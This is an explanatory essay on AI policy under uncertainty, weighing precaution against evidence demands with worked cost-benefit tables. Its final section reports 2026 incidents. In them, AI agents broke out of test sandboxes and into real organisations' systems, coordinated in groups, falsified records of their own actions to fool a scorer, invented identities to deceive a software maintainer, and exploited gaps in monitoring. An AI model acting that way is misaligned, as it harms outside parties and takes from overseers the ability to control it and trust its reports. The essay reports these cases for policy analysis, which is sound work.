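### The evidence dilemma

In the International AI Safety Report 2026, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules that are hard to remove, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues deliberately recommend no particular policy.

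The dilemma is worse for risks from abilities that AI doesn't yet have. Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, so officials can study real victims, even though nobody has good figures on how many there are. For risks from future abilities, the evidence comes from models, laboratory experiments and theory. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, although they were improving in relevant areas. A rule against loss of control would therefore be meant to prevent a harm that nobody could yet have observed.

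Companies have commercial reasons to keep what they know private, which delays the evidence further. Tests before release don't reliably predict what a model will do in use, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers can miss dangerous abilities. Major laws take years. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow 512-fold in the three years a law might take from first draft to enforcement.

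Early rules can miss their target. Some current rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Developers now also make models more capable by letting them reason for longer, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than one above it. Late rules can also fail, because once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, nobody can recall the copies. If researchers discover a danger a year later, a new rule can cover only future models.

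### Reasons the public can examine

One argument for waiting is that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom because of disputed beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and political philosophers call the requirement public justification. An official who restricts people because of a forecast must be able to explain the forecast to them, and can do that only if the forecaster has explained it to the official.

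Narayanan and Kapoor think explanation matters most when a policy is expensive and its costs fall unevenly. They give the example of restricting the release of open models, which would require the people and companies who benefit from them to make a sacrifice because of a speculative future risk. Bengio and colleagues agree that open models bring significant benefits, especially to researchers and firms with few resources. A large company that sells access to its own model would lose little from such a restriction and might gain customers.

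Other rules can also favour large companies. If compliance costs every developer $2 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.01% of it, while one with revenue of $10 million spends 20%. Restrictions can weaken defences against cyberattacks too. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use that ability to repair software and attackers can use it to break in, and Bengio and colleagues are uncertain which side will gain more. A ban on AI with this ability would stop law-abiding defenders from using it but might not stop attackers.

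Politicians have adopted this position. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, he wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers asked for a high standard of evidence only where a policy would be "highly committal". This narrower demand is easier to defend, because the standard rises with the harm a mistaken policy could do.

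Governments also accept different kinds of evidence in different fields. Health officials usually want randomised trials or observational data, while economic officials also act on theories and forecasts. When a central bank raises interest rates because of an inflation forecast, millions of people pay more for their mortgages. But the bank can publish its model and its past errors, and nobody who forecasts human extinction can do both.

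However, the requirement of public justification applies to the state and not to companies. A company that builds a dangerous system also exposes people, without their agreement, to a risk they could reasonably reject. Ordinary law handles many such cases by letting victims sue afterwards, but that works badly if the harm is too large for the company to pay for or leaves no working courts.

Officials can also justify a rule without giving a probability of extinction. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anyone can examine that reason and ask how the developers ran the tests. But it supports a rule about biological weapons much more strongly than it supports a general halt.

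### Answers that may come too late

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at Resolution and previously at the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50%. He uses this rough figure to express how many basic disputes about AI's future remain open. He thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, but he expects the disputes to stay open until it is too late to change course. He therefore wants a pause in AI development now.

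Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language article, quotes Irving from the British Express on how he arrived at the figure. He used to give a range of 10% to 90%, but later decided that the honest thing was to give the middle. He does not expect his estimate to leave that range before it is clear whether humanity survives.

Taking the middle of the range is reasonable for someone who has to decide. If they think every value between 10% and 90% is equally plausible, they should act as though the probability were 50%. Critics can fairly ask why the range starts at 10%. A range starting at 0.01% would have a different middle, and Irving's doubts about precision are no reason to reject that range.

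Irving, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that there is little evidence that could change people's minds about extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't use estimates of this risk, while Irving concludes that governments shouldn't wait for better ones. The two sides disagree about who should bear the consequences of ignorance, since Narayanan and Kapoor's view requires people who want restrictions to wait until they can justify them, while Irving's requires the companies to wait.

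In his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio replied to people who think AGI is decades away that nobody knows this, and that safety methods, laws and treaties may take many years to develop. He also rejected the comparison of concern about AI risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should decide how a person lives. He thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny.

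Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, makes a more specific argument for moving early. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He says developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later, when stopping matters most. On this view, slowing down is useful even if the danger is some way off, because those controls take time to build.

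Others want to ban the development of superintelligence. An open letter in October 2025 called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories included the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, according to Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban, and he argues that slowing down would do nothing to remove the threat. The signatories show that the idea has support across American politics, but most of them have no special knowledge of whether the danger is real.

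Some supporters of a ban don't rely on a principle for acting under uncertainty, because they are confident that building superintelligence now would lead to disaster. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods and understanding. This case for a ban depends on the technical argument that such systems are very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and many researchers who worry about AI are less confident in that argument.

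### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle already gives governments a way to approach harms that are serious but unproven. They adopted a weak form of it in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that if damage to the environment might be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for postponing" cost-effective measures against it. This rules out one excuse for inaction, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act, and it doesn't specify which measure to choose.

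The European Commission explained in February 2000 how it would apply the precautionary principle. Officials can invoke it when a preliminary scientific evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Their measures should be proportionate and consistent with how they treat similar risks. Officials should examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, and review the measures as science advances. They can also make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence.

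The condition about reasonable grounds excludes pure speculation, such as a fear of alien invasion. Applied to AI, it would probably allow regulators to act on the risk that models help novices make weapons, because developers' own tests raised that concern. Extinction is a harder case, because supporters of precaution can point to experiments in which models cheat or deceive, while sceptics answer that cheating on a test is very different from killing everyone. The principle does not specify how much evidence makes a concern reasonable, so people would still disagree about whether there is enough evidence to act, even though the threshold is lower.

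A strong form of the precautionary principle moves the burden of proof from the public to the people who propose an activity. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of environmental scientists and campaigners wrote in 1998, takes this form. Under the 2025 letter on superintelligence, developers would likewise have to wait for a consensus that their work is safe, even if nobody had shown that it is dangerous.

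In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong form gives no guidance because every option carries risks. A ban on a new medicine protects patients from side effects but exposes them to the disease. If a government must avoid every action that could cause serious harm, it may neither approve the medicine nor ban it. Sunstein thinks people believe the principle tells them what to do only because they notice some risks and overlook others. He accepts the weak form and also defends special precautions against the worst catastrophes when nobody can estimate their probability.

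In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) objects to a pause in AI development, arguing that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. wolajacy claims that investment has driven much of AI's recent progress and that momentum, once lost, will be difficult to regain, so a pause meant to last two years could last decades.

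A supporter of precaution can reply that humanity can recover from a delay but not from extinction. That reply is strong against wolajacy's claim about investment, since AI has lost its funding before and recovered. But delay could also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, so that a one-year pause would lead to 600,000 deaths. With 8.3 billion people alive, the pause would save more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.007 percentage points. If AI would prevent 20% of deaths, the pause would have to lower that chance by about 0.14 points. Nobody has measured either effect, but anyone who supports or opposes a pause is assuming something about both.

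### Rules that produce evidence

Officials can act while they are still learning. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that governments that want to base policy on evidence should start with rules that produce it.

They first argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can quickly test whether a model insults a group of people, but it takes much more work to find the subtle associations that remain after a developer has trained the insults away.

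New kinds of disaster leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record was one reason that engineers neglected warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 28% chance of disaster on each flight would still survive nine flights about one time in twenty. Similarly, a few years without an AI catastrophe do not rule out a substantial risk, especially since the systems change every few months.

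Companies can also demand evidence in order to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues describe how companies did this in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues also criticise the 2024 article by Bommasani and his co-authors for not listing business affiliations held by five of its seventeen authors. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

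This history is a good reason to ask who is calling for more research, but it does not show that the call is wrong this time. Doctors already had strong evidence that smoking was harmful when the tobacco companies denied it, whereas the evidence on whether AI could cause human extinction is thin no matter who describes it. Readers should trust an author's judgement less if the author has undisclosed interests, but they can still assess the argument that policies imposing heavy burdens need better evidence than policies imposing light ones.

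Casper and colleagues accept much of that argument. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they improve that understanding.

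Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such rules. Governments could set up institutes to study AI and make developers register their most advanced systems. Developers would have to assess risks, let outsiders do the same, record how much compute they use and report serious incidents. The law would protect employees who report violations. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the goals in February 2025. The United Kingdom and the United States had each fully adopted one, by setting up a national AI institute.

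Compulsory documentation matters because companies otherwise have a reason not to record risks. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that opposing lawyers may show engineers' emails to a jury. In the 1981 case Grimshaw v. Ford, internal documents about risk helped an injured passenger win against the carmaker. If every developer has to assess and record its risks, none can protect itself by leaving them unrecorded, and courts can compare companies' precautions.

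This approach has wide support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, recommends that policymakers seek more transparency and reporting from leading developers to help research on shared risks. Outside researchers also need legal protection, because many companies' terms of service forbid the deliberate attacks needed to test how easily a model can be misused. In 2024, about 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour for such work done in good faith. According to Bengio and colleagues, China, the EU and the United States have all begun to use measures that speed up the production of evidence.

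Critics object that 15 duties would be a burden. Casper and colleagues answer that major developers have already promised the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments, and that paperwork is far less burdensome than a ban. They also defend using a compute threshold to decide who must register, because a badly chosen threshold would make a few companies fill in forms unnecessarily, a much smaller mistake than wrongly prohibiting a product. Some critics worry that reports will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that a democratic society shouldn't need protection from information.

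The bigger weakness is that reporting alone does not prevent harm. Incident reports help when the incidents are small enough to learn from. Risk assessments help only if officials can tell careful ones from careless ones, which requires staff whom governments struggle to recruit from better-paid jobs. If Irving is right that the main disputes will not be settled until it is too late, a government could collect excellent reports and still fail to act.

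### A worked decision

Some of this disagreement disappears when the costs are written down. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss L and has a probability p if nobody adopts a rule. The rule costs c and cuts the expected loss by a fraction r. It then saves p × r × L on average, and it pays if

p > c / (r × L)

Covid-19 cost the world economy roughly $10 trillion by the IMF's estimates. If an AI disaster would cause a loss of that size (L) and a rule would reduce the expected loss by 10% (r), the rule's expected saving is $1 trillion times p, the probability of the disaster without the rule. A rule that costs $1 billion, such as a reporting duty with an agency to read the reports, is worth its cost if p is above 0.1%. The threshold is 1% for a $10 billion rule and 20% for a $200 billion rule, such as a long delay to new models.

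People's actual estimates can be compared with these thresholds. The superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave median chances of extinction by AI of 0.38% and 3%. In a survey from December 2024, a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter put it at 25% or more, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

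| Estimate of p | $1 billion rule | $10 billion rule | $200 billion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median) | Pays | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| 3% (tournament experts' median) | Pays | Pays | Does not pay |
| 10% (surveyed researchers' median) | Pays | Pays | Does not pay |
| 25% (surveyed researchers' upper quartile) | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| 50% (Irving) | Pays | Pays | Pays |

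The cheapest rule is worth its cost under every estimate in the table, even though the estimates differ by a factor of more than 100. Whether the expensive rule is worth its cost depends on which estimate is used. The lowest quarter of superforecasters, whose estimates were close to zero, might reject even the cheapest rule. But extinction would cost far more than $10 trillion, and lesser disasters could also cost that much, so the chance of losing at least $10 trillion must be higher than the chance of extinction.

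This also gives officials a way to justify a cheap rule to the public. They only have to explain why it isn't safe to assume that p is below 0.1%, which is a much weaker claim than saying that p is 10%.

Readers can still reject the other numbers. In the formula, p is the probability without the rule, but the estimates in the table come from people who may already expect governments to act. A commenter on Hanania's article pointed out that optimistic forecasts probably take future regulation into account. If a forecaster says 2% because she expects strict laws, nobody can use her estimate to argue that the laws are unnecessary.

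### Where the calculation breaks down

The fraction r is at least as uncertain as p. Bengio and colleagues report that evidence on whether risk management for AI works in practice is limited, partly because companies report so few incidents. These are the thresholds if the rule is less effective than assumed:

| Share of the loss that the rule prevents (r) | $1 billion rule pays if p is above | $200 billion rule pays if p is above |
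|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 20% |
| 1% | 1% | Never pays |
| 0.1% | 10% | Never pays |

If r is 1%, the expensive rule costs more than it could save, even if the catastrophe is certain. If r is 0.1%, people who disagree about p will disagree about the cheap rule as well. To show that even a cheap rule is a good bet, someone has to explain how it would prevent part of the harm.

Rules can also backfire, and Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development are likely to. Strict rules in one country might move development to another with weaker rules, or leave so many systems dependent on a few companies' models that one fault spreads widely. Suppose a rule has a 60% chance of cutting the loss by 10% and a 40% chance of raising it by 10%. On average it cuts the loss by only 2%, so p must be five times as high to justify it. The $1 billion rule now needs p above 0.5%, and the $200 billion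 rule breaks even only if the catastrophe is certain. If a rule is as likely to raise the loss by 10% as to cut it by 10%, no estimate of p can justify it.

A large enough L causes the opposite problem, because it can justify anything. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety. He considers the argument that if mathematicians can cut the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they save over eight million lives in expectation. This is right if the chance falls by 0.1 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.9%. If they remove a thousandth of a 10% risk, the figure is about 830,000. Both are large numbers for the work of a small institute, and the 0.1% is an assumption.

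If each life is valued at $10 million, close to the figure that American agencies use, the loss from extinction is about $83 quadrillion, even without counting future generations. With r at 10%, the $200 billion rule is worth its cost if p is above about one in 40,000. A rule that cost the world's entire output for a year, more than $110 trillion, would be worth its cost if p were above about 1.3%. Most of the surveyed researchers put p higher than that, but hardly anyone would accept that such a rule is justified. The calculation leaves out the enormous number of people who would die in a year without any output.

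The same multiplication can support the other side. If wolajacy is right that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, then a ban also has an enormous L, and a tiny chance that a pause becomes permanent could outweigh all its benefits. When both sides can enter losses that large, the answer depends on which loss they enter first. The formula is more useful when the losses are of a size people have seen before and someone can defend the value of r.

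### What evidence would be worth

The formula can also be used to estimate what information is worth. Suppose an official thinks there is a 70% chance that the danger is small, with p at 1%, and a 30% chance that it is large, with p at 50%. Her average p is 15.7%, which is below 20%, so she should reject the $200 billion rule. If she could learn from company reports which case is true, she would adopt the rule only when p is 50%. The rule would then save $500 billion on average, for a net gain of $300 billion. She has a 30% chance of being in that case, so the reports are worth up to $90 billion to her. Even with a one in twenty chance of giving her the answer, they would be worth $4.5 billion, which is more than the $1 billion they cost.

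This is the best argument for rules that produce evidence, but it depends on how much the delay matters. The official waits for the reports before she adopts the expensive rule, and a late rule may prevent less harm. If the delay halves r to 5%, the rule saves $250 billion when the danger is large, and the reports are worth at most $15 billion. If the delay cuts r to 4% or less, the reports are worth nothing, because the rule no longer saves more than it costs by the time she has them. Irving in effect believes that AI is in this last situation. Casper and colleagues assume that enough time remains to use what companies report.

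### Unequal costs

Many people who want governments to plan for an early AGI say that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues compare the two mistakes. If AI that transforms society arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may release AI with dangerous abilities and no safeguards, and governments may improvise contradictory rules. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have spent money early on experts, testing and monitoring, all of which remain useful.

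However, Sarma and colleagues warn that money spent on speculative scenarios cannot go to present problems. Poorly designed rules favour established companies over start-ups, concentrate power in a few laboratories and can severely weaken defensive tools. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. Because these losses are spread out and come late, Sarma and colleagues think people underrate them compared with a vivid disaster. They add that the argument from unequal losses can justify almost any amount of spending if taken to extremes.

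The benefits of regulation can be just as hard to see as its costs. If a rule prevents a disaster, nobody learns which disaster it prevented, while the companies that pay for the rule know what it costs and can complain to their representatives. Politicians therefore won't necessarily neglect the costs of regulation more often than its benefits.

The argument for early preparation also depends on the policy. It works well for funding experts and testing laboratories, which remain useful if AGI comes late. It works much less well for a ban, because twenty years without useful systems would be a real loss if the danger never existed. People who use the argument to support a ban overlook this difference.

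Sarma and colleagues recommend measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as ways to evaluate AI systems and track their progress, and forums where governments can coordinate. A better forecast wouldn't necessarily end the disagreement. An official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still choose differently, because they have different aims and tolerate different risks.

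They also compare AGI with the contingencies that defence planners prepare for, such as a conflict over Taiwan. Planners write a plan for a war without first agreeing on how likely it is. In the same way, a government can draft an expensive rule, decide who would enforce it and consult the companies affected without yet imposing it. This costs little compared with the rule itself, and if evidence of a large danger arrives, the government can impose the rule sooner, when it would be more effective.

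## What the 2026 incidents changed about risks once called hypothetical

Opponents of an AI rule often call the danger behind it hypothetical, but that word covers several grades of evidence. A danger may rest only on an argument, or it may have appeared in laboratory tests, caused an incident without serious harm, or caused documented harm. Several dangers moved up this scale in 2026, even though researchers still disagreed by decades about when AGI would arrive.

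| Danger | Highest grade of evidence | Best evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Documented harm | Criminals use AI tools to break into computer systems and steal data |
| Loss of control | Incident without serious harm | AI agents attacked outside organisations that nobody had told them to attack |
| Help with biological weapons | Laboratory tests, with mixed results | Developers' tests raised concern, but AI did not significantly help novices in a randomised trial |
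| Extinction | Argument only | Reasoning about systems that nobody has built |

The grades rank dangers by how directly people have observed them, not by how probable or severe they are. Cotra points out that researchers once debated whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision. Companies have since done all three. An argument can gain support as its assumptions come true, long before the harm it predicts occurs.

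Some events are less serious than an incident with a victim but more worrying than a failure in an experiment designed to provoke one. On 18 November, for example, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written programs for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran them, so no email was copied.

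### The intrusions

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out, took over parts of OpenAI's research systems, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. No person had told them to do so. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

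Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test's automatic scorer worked. Early accounts, including one in Fortune (2026), had described them as looking for the test's answers. The agents could already work out the answers, but their messages show that they expected the scorer to reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results. Many of the tasks were also impossible,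 because the test included software flaws that nobody could exploit as instructed.

Agents falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. The examples were small, and the agents were trying to mislead the scorer, but people read the same records.

The investigation had limits that make its exact counts less certain. It took six days on site, OpenAI could remove confidential information, and the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 of them. These limits don't cast doubt on the intrusion itself, which Hugging Face had disclosed before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

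OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. In the most serious case, models reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, harmful code a model had published ran on 15 real computers.

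In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a different problem in a test of agents' hacking skills, for which it had deliberately given them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade its maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI describes the agent's behaviour as goal-directed deception of a kind that had been "largely theoretical" until recently.

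In June an OpenAI agent had also accessed non-public data in a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, which runs the portal, until September. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry in October that OpenAI's response "was not good enough". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that documents released on 23 November describe the delays in more detail, and that there is no evidence the agent reached patients' records.

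| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in three organisations | From April | Anthropic's review of old records, 23 to 24 July |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | June | OpenAI's email to Services Australia, September |
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July; OpenAI's investigation, 20 July |
| Agents in AISI's tests | 25 to 28 July | AISI's security alert, 28 July |

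More cases have come to light since then. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists a Google Gemini model that entered the systems of three companies in May. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form against instructions (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for others. The number of known incidents will probably rise for some time even if the agents' behaviour improves.

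### Pauses in training and release

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds that the company also paused some training.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. *Doomsday tech*, an article from the news agency AFP published by Prothom Alo, reports that the pause lasted two weeks and that worries about models' hacking abilities had also delayed some OpenAI and Anthropic releases in the United States.

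In September a configuration error gave another OpenAI research model limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and some succeeded through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while evading its monitors.

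On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The two OpenAI pauses together lasted about 25 days. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 15% in 25 days, so OpenAI lost at most that much progress, and probably less because other research continued. The pauses show that a leading company can stop and restart large training runs within weeks. They are weaker evidence that companies would accept a long delay. OpenAI chose to make both pauses, and Anthropic had removed its pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate if it paused alone.

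### Poor security or early loss of control

Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at the University of Cambridge, thinks the Hugging Face breach shows little about AI's power, and told Live Science it was "incompetence on both sides". He said engineers isolate risky programs all the time, and he and his colleagues designed a system that lets Britain's National Health Service work on confidential data behind two firewalls. Gary Marcus likewise thinks OpenAI's ordinary safeguards, which the company had reduced for the test, would have prevented the attack.

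OpenAI's own records support part of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. One internal team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious that activity was. Anthropic regards its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. Anthropic has an interest in that reading, although it published the facts that count against it.

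The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that it had reached a real company's systems, but it continued the attack each time. Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. Only the newest model, an internal one, stopped. This could mean that better models behave better, as Anthropic cautiously suggests, but three models in three different situations can't establish a trend.

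AISI's findings are harder to attribute to bad isolation, because its agents had permission to use the internet and did not try to leave their test environment. Some of the tasks were misconfigured and looked impossible, which may have pushed the agents towards riskier methods. But in some runs an agent behaved the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. AISI also lists as a contributing factor that nobody had explicitly told the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people. Still, internet access alone doesn't lead ordinary software to invent identities to deceive a stranger.

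In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) describes the conduct in AISI's results as "genie behavior", like a genie that grants a wish in a way the person never wanted. The phrase also fits most of the other incidents, in which agents were pursuing a task that people had set. But OpenAI reports that some of the agents in July stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and information for the group.

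Crowcroft also dismissed the attacks as "script kiddie automation", the work of an unskilled hacker running other people's tools, and said the agents had reached nothing confidential. This describes Anthropic's cases fairly well, since those models used basic and familiar techniques, but not OpenAI's, where agents exploited previously unknown flaws and obtained private data.

Poor security explains how the agents could reach their targets, and the models' training explains why they attacked them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI similarly concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The disagreement over the cause matters because better isolation is cheap and well understood, while nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will stop when it should.

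Whether any of these incidents was a loss of control depends on the definition. A UN scientific panel defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that "significant loss of control events" are already happening, and cites the agents that took over part of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for more than a week. But people could stop the agents as soon as they noticed them. OpenAI began to shut down the test runs on the day its alert went off, and AISI ended its own within an hour.

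Detection is therefore the weak point, so the falsified records and monitoring gaps that METR and Redwood reported are more troubling than the data the agents took. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. The July incidents don't refute this, because the agents made little effort to hide from people, but the incidents do show that developers may not notice for days, or even months, when such an ability is used.

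### The biology trial

The evidence on biological weapons has changed less, and some of it points the other way. The tests that led developers to add safeguards in 2025 mostly measured a model's answers, which may not show whether a beginner can use them in a laboratory.

Hong and colleagues tested this directly in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They divided 153 novices into a group that could use AI and a group that had only the internet, and asked them to carry out a series of laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses. About 5% of the AI group completed the core series, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, but those differences were not statistically significant either.

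The trial is better evidence than any exam score, and it counts against the fear that chatbots had already made dangerous laboratory work easy for beginners. Someone who treats the Hugging Face breach as evidence of danger should accept the trial as evidence of safety, at least for the models it covered. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the success rate from 7% to 14%, a trial this size would have found no significant difference about 70% of the time.

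The trial also used models from mid-2025. By the month of publication, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon on software tasks several times longer than that of any model available when the trial began. Nobody knows whether newer models would help novices more, because software tasks are a poor guide to laboratory skill and no comparable trial has used the models of 2026. Hong and colleagues also didn't study people with scientific training, who would need different help and might make better use of it. Russell thinks that over the next year or two human misuse of AI, such as a terrorist attack, is a greater risk than AI acting alone.

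### From small incidents to catastrophe

Cyberattack is the only danger in the table with well-documented harm. On 13 November the FBI warned that hackers were using an AI-driven tool to automate intrusions, from finding a target to stealing data, according to AND Magazine's *Part 2*, citing USA Today. More such harm is therefore close to certain, though its scale is unknown.

Forecasts of larger harm still rest on argument. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The July incident makes this more plausible because it demonstrated the cooperation and persistence such a swarm would need, but it did not show that agents could keep control of millions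 of machines while the owners tried to take them back.

The argument that AI will cause human extinction is even further from being established. It depends on AI pursuing goals by means that people reject, resisting attempts to stop it, and having the power to overcome humanity. The incidents are evidence that AI will use such means and weak evidence that it will resist being stopped, but they provide no evidence about whether it could overcome humanity. Russell himself stresses that fears of extinction don't concern current systems. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, nevertheless puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific".

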